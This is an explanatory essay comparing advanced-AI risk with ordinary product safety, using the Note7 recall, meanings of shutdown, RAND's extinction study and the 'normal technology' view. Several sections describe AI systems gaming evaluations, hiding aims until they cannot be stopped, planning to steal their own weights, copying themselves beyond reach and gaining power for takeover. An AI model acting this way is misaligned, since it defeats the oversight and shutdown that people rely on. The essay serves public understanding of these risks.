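# Whether advanced AI poses risks different in kind from ordinary engineering failures, and whether it could be shut down

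## Ordinary safety failures, advanced AI and what shutdown means

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, whether they exist already or companies expect to build them. Some researchers think such systems could cause civilisational-scale harm, meaning harm that kills a large share of humanity or lastingly destroys its institutions or its control over its future, and that people might be unable to switch them off in time. Others expect problems like those caused by cars, drugs and power stations, and expect testing, regulation and repair to deal with them. Much of this disagreement depends on what ordinary safety methods can do, so this section starts with those methods.

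### How product safety works

Safety engineers use the words "hazard" and "risk" more strictly than people do in everyday speech. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A phone battery is therefore a hazard even if it never catches fire. The British product-safety regulator, OPSS, uses the same wording and also counts processes, premises and activities as hazards. Risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The EU's AI Act defines it in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*).

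Something can be safe by these definitions and still be quite dangerous. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on a society's current values and on what can be achieved at a reasonable cost. They also warn that the public misunderstands the word "safe", which means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. The word does not cover hazards that nobody has recognised.

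A manufacturer first works out who will use the product and how, including predictable misuse. It then lists the hazards at every stage from installation to disposal and estimates the risk of each. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer changes something and repeats the assessment. ISO/IEC rank designing the hazard out as the best change. Guards and protective devices come next, because even good ones can fail, and instructions come last, because people may not follow them. Emergency stop equipment supplements these measures. Tests then show whether the measures work.

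When something goes wrong, engineers also need to know how to put the system in a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it without its causing harm. For many machines the safe state is off, but not for an aircraft in flight. The definition in *Safe State*, an entry in the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon, comes from an ISO technical report and includes two qualifications. Some safe states last only as long as someone keeps controlling the process, and a state that is safe in one respect can increase the danger in another.

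A manufacturer can recall faulty units that have already reached customers. The AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to get a system returned, taken out of service or disabled after its provider has handed it over.

Samsung's Galaxy Note7 went through the whole cycle in five months. The phone went on sale on 19 August 2016, and batteries soon began to catch fire. Samsung stopped sales on 2 September and announced a formal recall on 15 September with the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. The notice, CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016), listed 92 American reports of overheating and told owners to stop using the phone and power it down. Samsung then shipped replacements with batteries from a different supplier, and some of those caught fire as well. A second notice followed on 13 October, CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on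 Additional Incidents* (2016), covering all of the roughly 1.9 million phones sold in the United States. It gave 96 reports of overheating, with 13 of burns and 47 of property damage. (The September notice had given higher figures for both.)

Consumerist's *Samsung Investigation Reveals New Details About Note7 Battery Failures* (2017) reports that 700 engineers tested 200,000 phones and 30,000 loose batteries and found two unrelated flaws. In the first supplier's batteries, the pouch pressed on a corner of the electrodes and bent them. In the second supplier's batteries, uneven welds left sharp burrs that could pierce the layer separating the electrodes. Loose batteries failed about as often as complete phones, which suggested that the rest of the hardware was not the cause. One outside battery maker, however, blamed the industry's push for thinner phones. Samsung (2017) responded with an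 eight-point battery check and an advisory group of outside scientists.

By mid-January 2017 owners had returned 97 per cent of the American phones. A former executive director of the commission told Consumerist that recalls have often recovered less than half. Samsung had the advantage of being able to reach the phones directly. It sent them 23 million text messages and gradually disabled them through software updates. But Pressman (2016), in *Here’s How Samsung Will Disable Unreturned Galaxy Note 7 Devices*, reported that Verizon, the largest American carrier, would not pass on the update that stopped the phones from charging. Verizon's reason was that some owners had no other phone and might need to call for help, so disabling a phone to make its battery safe could put its owner at risk.

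### What the practice takes for granted

Many conditions had to hold for this to end well. The first was that each accident was small. A burning Note7 could injure someone or destroy a Jeep, and one led to the evacuation of an airliner, but the damage any single phone could do was limited. Samsung could therefore be wrong about the replacements, find out from further fires, and still recover.

The phones also failed mostly one at a time, even though every phone with a given supplier's battery shared a design or a production line. A shared flaw can make many units fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. But going by the reports, only about one American phone in 20,000 overheated, and a short circuit in one did not affect the others. Samsung and the commission could therefore act while nearly all the phones were still intact.

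Another condition, obvious for a phone, is that the product does not respond to its operators' plans. Samsung could announce weeks ahead that it was going to disable the phones without making them any harder to disable. Whether this would hold for an AI system that can read the announcement is one of the main points in dispute.

Samsung's tests were informative because they resembled use. Its engineers charged phones quickly and slowly, with the back covers on and off, while running different software, and charging a phone in a test facility is much like charging it at home. Tests of AI systems may not resemble use so closely. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an expert assessment, says that "evaluation gaming", in which a system performs differently under test than it does in use, makes tests before release less reliable.

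Finally, the institutions that investigated the accidents survived them. Samsung discovered both flaws because customers' phones caught fire, and the company, its outside laboratories and the regulator could then spend months finding the cause. Product safety depends heavily on this kind of learning, which would be impossible after an accident that destroyed the institutions responsible for investigating it.

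The claim that advanced AI is "different in kind" from an ordinary product can mean that any one of these five conditions fails. The conditions can fail separately, so evidence that one fails is not automatically evidence that another does. For example, a system that never resisted anyone could still have the same flaw in a million running copies, and a system that did resist might be too weak for its resistance to matter. Much confusion comes from treating the phrase as a single claim.

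These differences may well be a matter of degree, since damage has always varied in size and tests have never matched use perfectly. But a very large difference of degree can have the same practical effect as a difference in kind, and the label then matters little to someone deciding what precautions to take. Suppose the worst plausible accident grew from a burned Jeep to a ruined city. Risk would be defined the same way, with a higher severity, but engineers would lose the option of shipping a fix, discovering that it is also faulty, and trying again.

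The restriction to recognised hazards is also a problem for AI, because people are still working out what its hazards are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The Note7 posed a mild version of this problem for about two months, causing some burns and costing a lot of money.

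### Models, weights, inference and agents

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. A company makes one by training, in which a program adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the function's outputs fit the training data. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model. The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Most of the argument about advanced AI concerns these models and their successors.

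Running a trained model to produce outputs or actions is called inference. One set of weights can support many runs at once, for different customers in different countries. The model is therefore distinct from any particular run of it, and stopping one run leaves the model intact.

Most inference happens in data centres, so a question typed into a phone is usually sent to one and answered there. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) describes data centres as sprawling facilities with thousands of machines and backup systems that preserve the work in an outage, and a single AI service may use several of them in different parts of the world. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, third-party data centres currently host nearly all AI systems. Open-weight models are the important exception. CFG's *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines these as systems whose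 parameters (the weights) anyone can freely download and adapt. A person who has downloaded one can run it without the developer's help or knowledge.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* notes that a tool that drafts an email to a supplier carries different risks from one that is allowed to send it, and that checking an invoice is different from paying it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the finding, from early 2026, that agents could complete a variety of software tasks with little oversight but became less reliable as the number of steps grew. Such limits have been changing quickly.

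### Four meanings of shutdown

People often call any means of stopping an AI system in an emergency a kill switch, a term from machinery. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, says that in a factory one big switch shuts off all the machines, while for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality" (quoted in Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, 2026). Part of the difficulty is that people use "shutdown" for at least four actions, some far harder than others.

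The easiest kind of shutdown is stopping a run. If a company's agent starts paying the wrong invoices, and the company controls the computer, it can end the program, cut the network connection or cut the power. "You literally unplug a cable", Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall. This ends the run, but it may not cancel an instruction the agent has already sent to a bank, an example Gulf News gives. Someone still has to check what is in progress elsewhere.

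Withdrawing a service means that a provider stops offering a model to its customers. Anthropic, an American AI developer, did this in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received a government order at 5:21 in the afternoon of 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had no means of separating foreign users from American ones, Mondaq explains, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. It also asked Amazon Web Services to revoke access in every region, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. This was disruptive for customers and, as a technical matter, quick. It was also reversible: Fable 5 later came back, as the title of *Fable’s Return and Fallout* indicates. Withdrawing a service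 does not require anyone to delete the weights. (The AI Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly, for keeping a system from reaching the market in the first place. Disabling a system that customers already have would be closer to the Act's "recall".)

If the aim is instead to prevent anyone from running the model again, every copy must be removed. *Beyond the Binary* concludes that nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has released it. Samsung could tolerate the missing 3 per cent of Note7s, some 57,000 phones in the United States, because their number could not grow. Model weights can be copied like any other file, so a 97 per cent recall of a released model would achieve almost nothing if the remaining holders went on sharing it. The developer also has no equivalent of Samsung's software update that would reach them. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, a security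 executive makes the broader point that AI is now on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

The last meaning of shutdown is giving up a technology, which did not happen after the Note7 fires. Samsung abandoned the phone for good, but it and the rest of the industry kept using lithium-ion batteries, the component that had burned. A battery developer told Consumerist that safer designs were available to anyone who would accept a bulkier phone or a shorter battery life. Too much depended on the technology for a few dozen burns to end its use, and it is hard to say that keeping it was the wrong decision. People may come to depend on AI in a similar way. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the head of a company that monitors agents compares a universal switch for AI to shutting down the internet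 globally.

Two people can therefore disagree about whether we could "just turn it off" and both be correct. Vermeer calls a local cutoff technically trivial and a worldwide one almost impossible. Kill-switch proposals tend to concern the first two meanings, since a developer can stop its own runs and withdraw its own service. The more alarming scenarios usually involve the third, in which copies run on computers the developer does not control.

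### Three views

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) groups people in this debate by what they expect AI to become: those who see current AI as hype, those who see it as a powerful but normal technology, and those who see it as the beginnings of an autonomous power that might escape human control. It has no separate group for researchers who study accidents in complex systems, whose position depends less on forecasts.

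Three views matter most to the question of whether safety methods and shutdown would work. The first is that advanced AI is a different kind of hazard, the second is that it is a normal technology, and the third is that system safety already describes its dangers. System safety is the branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people. People who hold these views disagree about whether an AI system would resist shutdown, whether anyone could stop copies spread across many computers, and whether people would be willing to stop them. They also disagree about whether small failures give warning, whether anyone can measure the risk, and whether engineers can build an emergency stop that governments could require.

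## The view that advanced AI is a different kind of hazard

In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing asked where people would stand if machines came to think better than they did. Perhaps we could keep the machines subservient, he said, "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he expected that we would still feel humbled. In a lecture that year, however, he said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* traces the history of the field from speculation to what it calls AI existential safety, the prevention of AI risks comparable to human extinction or worse.

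Turing did not explain how anyone would recognise a strategic moment. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that people might miss it. His 1960 paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* argued that a machine can finish its work long before anyone understands what it is doing, so that human criticism comes too late. He compared the operators to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Operators who lack information about what the machine is doing would not know when to switch it off. In one modest example, a man programmes his bottle factory for maximum productivity, and unsaleable bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

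Wiener also had evidence that machines could surprise their makers. Draughts programs that learned from past games could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He thought learning machines might one day control missile launches, but that fighting enough real wars to train one would probably wipe out humanity first. Designers would have to use war games instead, and if the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. A machine could cause such a disaster without resisting anyone, if it were fast, hard to follow and in charge of something irreversible.

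In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a system with harmful aims would have a strategic reason to behave well while people could still stop it, which makes good behaviour weak evidence of good aims. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took up Wiener's worry about purposes in *Human Compatible* (2019). Designers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and the more capable the machine is, the more damage a badly chosen objective does. Russell thinks people could keep control of a machine designed to stay unsure of what they want.

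Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are far more pessimistic. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. They expect the first superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like present methods. Their claims might not hold for a system that only matched skilled people.

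### The argument in five premises

These writers disagree about a good deal, but their common case comes to roughly five premises about advanced AI:

1. **Planning.** It can anticipate what people will do to stop it and plan accordingly.
2. **Speed.** It acts faster than its overseers can understand and respond.
3. **Opacity.** Its inner workings come from training and not from a designer, and nobody can yet read them reliably.
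4. **Shared flaws.** Every copy of a system has the same faults.
5. **One attempt.** Above some level of capability, the first serious failure may leave nobody able to try again.

If all five are true, nobody can deal with such a system the way Samsung dealt with the Note7, by learning about the fault from accidents and then correcting it. The argument also requires that training can give a system aims its developers did not intend. Many who hold this view add that nearly any aim would give a system a reason to keep itself running.

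The planning premise is partly conceptual, because an effective plan for achieving an aim takes into account any people who are an obstacle to it. Whether developers will build systems that pursue aims in this way is an empirical question. The Federation of American Scientists uses a national security formula in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and "threat" includes an actor's intentions. A phone battery has no intentions, but the Federation points out that if weak oversight let a powerful AI system escape control, a vulnerability would have become a threat. Product safety has no good way of handling this, but security engineers deal with scheming opponents all the time. Planning therefore distinguishes AI from a phone, but not from everything engineers have faced.

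Whether a machine is faster than people is an empirical question, and for many tasks computers have been faster since Wiener's day. Speed is also the easiest of the five to handle with ordinary engineering, because an automatic device, such as a household fuse, can respond where a person would be too slow. But the designer has to know in advance what the device should respond to, which is hard when the system's workings are opaque.

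The claim that AI systems are opaque is also empirical, and it describes present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems, whereas other engineers craft their products. Researchers are trying to work out what the numbers inside a model do, and if they succeeded, the premise would weaken or become false. Existing safety practice can deal with opaque components by leaving them out. A 2020 paper from the Institute for Security and Technology calls AI an "unassurable" technology and concludes that the most rigorous development practices would prohibit it in nuclear command systems. Leaving a component out works when the danger comes from where people install it, but helps much less if the danger comes from a system that can get into other places on its own.

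Copies of a model share flaws almost by definition, since their weights are identical, but they might not all fail together. Most Note7 phones never overheated, despite their shared flaws. Copies receive different inputs and might go wrong separately, but if the flaw is an aim they all pursue, they could cooperate. Proponents less often mention the advantage that a developer who corrects one set of weights can correct every copy under its control at once, which Samsung could not do with batteries.

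This view depends mostly on planning and on the claim that people would get only one attempt. If AI systems were fast, opaque and full of shared flaws, but people could always recover from their failures, the accidents might be terrible, yet people would learn from them as they did in aviation. Planning matters because a system that understood its position would not reveal itself through a small failure, so there might be no earlier accidents to learn from.

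### Why there might be only one attempt

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler explains part of the book's argument, which describes a gap between AI systems too weak to defeat humanity if they try and systems that would succeed. Researchers can test their ideas only on the weaker systems, but those ideas have to work the first time on the stronger ones. There might be no second chance, in part because a misaligned superintelligence (one whose aims conflict with people's) could copy itself across the internet, where nobody could unplug it.

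A system's situation changes at the gap along with its ability. Before the gap, a system that wanted control would gain nothing by trying to take it, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do later. Researchers cannot safely test how it would respond to a real opportunity. They can stage a false one, but a sufficiently capable system may recognise the staging. A method that made every earlier system behave well could then fail on the next one because of an ordinary flaw, perhaps one that researchers could have fixed with a month's work, but by then nobody would be able to fix it.

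Researchers can already use weaker systems to study deception, test methods of oversight and find out which training techniques go wrong. People who defend the argument sometimes confuse the claim that the first critical attempt must succeed with the much stronger claim that researchers can't learn from earlier experiments. The defensible form of the argument is that such work may be insufficient, and how insufficient depends on how much systems change before the critical attempt. Most of what researchers learn should carry over if systems change gradually, but much of it might not if one system redesigned itself or its successor in a short time.

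It is also unclear whether there is a single gap. An AI system could be capable of defeating one company's security but far too weak to defeat a government, let alone all of them. It might then fail disastrously and visibly, which would give people the warning that, according to the argument, they may never get. Adler leaves open how much damage an escaped system could do. Much depends on whether a capable system would wait until it was confident of winning. A system that had rivals, or expected its developer to replace it soon, might have to act sooner.

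On the other hand, "one attempt" may understate the problem, because every developer that crossed the gap would face its own first attempt. If, for illustration, five developers each had an independent 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five would succeed is about 77 per cent. Independence is a questionable assumption, since developers copy each other's methods, and an early success might help protect against later failures.

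Adler concludes that building superintelligence would be safe only if we knew with complete certainty that alignment would succeed the first time. No branch of engineering offers that certainty, so Adler's conclusion, taken literally, is a reason not to build superintelligence at all, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want. A more moderate version would be that the tolerable chance of failure is far lower for superintelligence than for a phone or an aircraft.

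### Space probes, reactors and computer security

In *Resources for Chapter 10*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares define alignment as reliably getting useful work from a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. They compare alignment with three fields in which engineers have struggled, and call the features that make those fields difficult "curses".

They use space probes as their model of a system that engineers cannot reach after launch. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in August 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The investigators thought a leak in the propulsion system was the most likely cause, but they could not be sure because they could not examine the probe. The comparison illustrates the gap between testing and use well, since no test on the ground quite reproduces months in space. It is much weaker on correction, because engineers can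 sometimes repair a distant probe or replace a lost one. When Voyager 1, some 24 billion kilometres away, began to send unreadable data in late 2023, engineers traced the fault to a failed memory chip and moved the affected code elsewhere. After the loss of Mars Observer, NASA launched another orbiter in 1996 with copies of several of the lost instruments. Unlike the AI they warn about, a probe does not conceal its condition from the engineers, and its failure does not kill them.

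Nuclear reactors illustrate a process that is fast, feeds on itself and has a narrow margin for error. In a reactor, each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. If each fission causes exactly one more on average, the power is steady, and if it causes more than one, the power grows. Most of the neutrons appear almost instantly, but in uranium-235 about 0.65 per cent appear after a delay, typically of seconds. As long as the average stays below roughly 1.0065, these delayed neutrons slow the growth enough for operators to act. Above that figure, power can multiply many times within a second. At Chernobyl in 1986, the reactor was already so unstable that inserting the control rods to shut it down made the reaction stronger for a brief period.

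AI could behave similarly if AI systems took over the research that improves AI, because each improvement would speed up the next. But physicists can calculate when a reactor will become dangerous, while nobody has a comparable figure for AI or knows whether it has a sharp threshold. Developers could therefore cross a threshold without noticing, but the comparison with a reactor is poor evidence that one exists. AI research also depends on chips and lengthy experiments, which do not multiply as neutrons do. And although Chernobyl caused harm, other operators could still change their reactors afterwards.

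Computer security adds the opponent missing from the other two comparisons. A program can work properly for millions of users and still have a flaw that lets an attacker in through one strange input, and attackers search for such flaws. Likewise, showing that an AI system behaves well in almost every situation does not show that it is secure against something searching for the exception. This comparison seems the closest of the three on planning, but it assumes that the system would search for a way out. That is the point in dispute, since a system that training had given the right aims would not do so. Security teams also learn from constant break-ins, nearly all of which they survive, so their field is a poor model for a problem that allows only one attempt.

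The comparisons make the premises easier to understand, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely failure is. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask which historical cases a proposal relies on. Aviation would suggest that people get better at preventing failures with practice, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares chose cases in which practice was expensive or came too late.

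### Routes to civilisational-scale harm

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) lists large-scale social harms, malicious use and an irreversible loss of control among the risks. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds new weapons, such as drone swarms, and takeover by the people who control a superintelligence. These risks depend on the five premises to very different degrees.

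Takeover by an AI system relies on nearly all of them. In the usual account, the system behaves well until it can run on computers that its developer does not control. It then acquires money, persuades or pays people to work for it, and gains enough influence over institutions or physical systems that removing every copy becomes impossible or too harmful. It does not have to kill many people at first. A slower version, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, might involve no hostile act.

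An engineered pandemic could be one step in an AI takeover, but it could also come from a human group that used AI as an adviser. In that case the AI system would not have to plan, deceive or resist anyone, so a person who rejects every premise about AI motives can still take the risk seriously. Stopping a run or withdrawing a service might well interrupt the group's work, but the biological knowledge needed for medicine overlaps with the knowledge needed for weapons. The scale of the harm comes from the pathogen, which spreads by itself once released.

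The potential severity of attacks on infrastructure is harder to judge. A cyberattack that cut off electricity, water or payments across a region could kill people, particularly if many utilities ran the same vulnerable software. To reach civilisational scale, the disruption would have to spread across many countries and outlast their stocks of food, fuel and spare parts. A cyberattack alone seems more likely to cause a severe but recoverable disaster. It would be more worrying if combined with a pandemic or a war, which would keep repair crews at home.

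### What current systems can do

According to the Federation of American Scientists, leading systems in May 2026 could write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help users plan multi-step scientific or operational tasks, though with uneven results. These abilities are useful for the routes just described and for much legitimate work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published early that year, judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to stop them. That judgement may be going out of date, because by September Axios was also reporting recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously,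 in ways that resembled the rogue AI of the more alarming predictions.

A takeover would require a system to combine these abilities over a long period, so success at any one of them proves fairly little, as does failure in a test if the system can tell it is being tested. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that companies have repeatedly observed AI systems planning to steal their own weights. It says the companies dismissed each case on the grounds that the system was too incompetent to succeed or the test was contrived. Both reasons may have been correct. Yudkowsky and Soares object that incompetence protects people only until the next improvement. That objection seems sound as far as it goes, but it leaves open whether such plans would appear outside a test.

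### RAND's test of the claim of scale

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon tested the most extreme claim about AI, that it could cause human extinction. They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They counted only extinction, not the collapse of society.

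Nuclear war did not meet that threshold. The authors found that even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People are too numerous and dispersed, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Pandemics were harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. But a combination of pathogens might be almost completely lethal, and the main obstacle to extinction would then be communities that isolated themselves. The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

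Their third scenario was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this a true extinction threat, but said it was unclear what AI would contribute.

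According to Vermeer, an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions from everyone else
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer and his co-authors conclude that the attempt would fail without all four capabilities. The last is a serious constraint at present, because a pandemic that killed the people who run power stations would also shut down the data centres. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he thinks it plausible that someone could build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

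In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replies that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 8,000. An AI system that had gained control in this way could take as long as it liked over anything further. The example leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and could occupy it. An AI system would need a substitute for that army, and the Observatory suggests that it could hire or manipulate people.

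The reply is more persuasive about the harms that RAND's threshold of extinction leaves out. A pathogen that killed 90 per cent of humanity would fall far short of extinction, leaving about 800 million people alive, but it would be civilisational-scale harm by any reasonable definition. A lasting loss of control would not require extinction either, since a system whose only goal was control could keep its human maintainers alive. RAND's findings are therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI could cause extinction easily or by mistake, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it could cause a catastrophe from which people might not recover.

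The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom shanzson quotes in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, says that a dog asked how its owner might kill it could think only of biting. The objection may be true, but no study of particular methods could answer it, and it does not help estimate how likely the outcome is. RAND did consider combinations of its three methods, and accepts that a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear strikes on the survivors followed.

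The two groups draw opposite conclusions about giving up the technology. Vermeer opposes giving it up because people care about the benefits of AI and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He prefers fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, which would reduce the danger whether or not AI was the cause. The Observatory regards this as waiting to see what happens and calls it irresponsible.

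## The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They would address AI's catastrophic risks mainly with general precautions of the kind Vermeer prefers. Their claim is partly a description of present AI, partly a forecast and partly advice. They describe the outcome they consider most typical, without giving probabilities, and leave out military AI.

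### Why they expect slow change

A new AI method affects the economy only after someone builds a product with it, people start using the product, and organisations change how they work. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, on the World Bank's website, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as an example of a product, and individuals making simple apps with the editor as an example of early adoption. Each stage has its own limits, so faster progress in methods does not necessarily speed up the later stages.

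Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. It did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganise the work and train people differently. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar pattern in the early figures for AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

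Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption further wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a more complex tool, shows why people are cautious. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in old records but would come too late to help a new patient.

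If they are right about this, people will see AI systems fail in unimportant jobs before relying on them for important ones, and stopping a system will rarely be an emergency.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A system could solve very hard problems and still have almost no power if it had no money, no network access and no authority over anyone. Humans have changed little biologically since prehistory, but better knowledge and tools now let them alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" obscures this distinction by implying that a sufficiently clever system would automatically control the world.

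Distinguishing an AI system's capability from its power points to two ways to prevent a disaster. People can stop a capable system from gaining power, or they can try to ensure that a powerful system does no harm. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly doubt the first is possible and work on the second, known as alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is less dependable and would concentrate on withholding power from AI systems.

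They also doubt that AI will far outperform people who use AI. Chess is a special case because rapid calculation decides the game. Few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. When one does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the part that must be fast, and people keep control of the whole. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

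The distinction between capability and power is useful, but it does not rule out a system using its capabilities to gain power. For example, a system that is good at finding flaws in software might use them to get access that nobody gave it. The view therefore depends heavily on the controls meant to prevent this.

### The controls in a working example

Narayanan and Kapoor reject two extremes: trusting the model to make safety decisions by itself, and having a person approve every action. Requiring approval for every action tends to turn into rubber-stamping or to lose out to a cheaper, less safe competitor. They list a number of methods between these extremes, drawn from system safety, computer security and related fields.

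Before the agent starts work, the hospital audits it by running it on past records and comparing its orders with what patients turned out to need. An audit should catch faults that are already present, like the antibiotics problem in Epic's program. The hospital also follows the principle of least privilege, giving the agent only the access its job requires. The agent can see stock levels and order from approved suppliers, but it cannot read patients' records, add a supplier or raise its own spending limit. These limits reduce the damage if the agent makes a mistake or an outsider tricks it.

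If the spending limit is important enough, engineers can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They would prove that no sequence of orders can get past the code that enforces the limit. The proof would rule out bugs in that code, but it would not help if someone had set the limit too high.

While the agent is running, monitoring alerts a pharmacist to unusual orders, so that a person can deal with problems that no fixed rule covers. A circuit breaker automatically stops all orders when they pass a certain total in an hour, which limits failures that happen too fast for the pharmacist to catch. Financial markets added new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Stopping the agent is not enough to make the situation safe, because the hospital still needs medicines. It also needs a fail-safe,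 perhaps a simple rule that reorders each drug when two weeks' supply is left. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend making actions reversible where possible, which the hospital could do by holding each order for an hour before sending it.

These controls don't require anyone to know the agent's aims, which is an advantage over alignment. But they work best if they fail independently. An agent looking for a way around them might find one weakness that defeats several, particularly if they all run on computers it can reach.

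### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Controls like these are Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to accidents. They hold the companies that develop and use AI responsible for preventing accidents, and expect market forces to motivate much of that effort, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Regulation should address what the market does not. They concede that this approach might fail if one company became so large that its mistake would be a disaster for everyone, for instance if its agent controlled nearly all consumer devices and destroyed the data on them. They treat that as a reason to prevent such concentration.

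"AI as Normal Technology" defines an arms race as competitors using ever more powerful AI without adequate oversight. Companies in meatpacking, steamboats and mining once competed by neglecting safety, and stopped when regulation made them bear the cost. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and General Motors gave up on it. The outcome was worse in social media, and the paper suggests one reason is that harm there is much harder to trace to a product.

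"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI races between countries to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, because a reactor accident mostly hurts the country that allowed it. The same would be true of a failed hospital system, but not of a system that could spread to computers abroad. The paper also excludes military AI, so its argument does not cover the kind of race that many people fear most.

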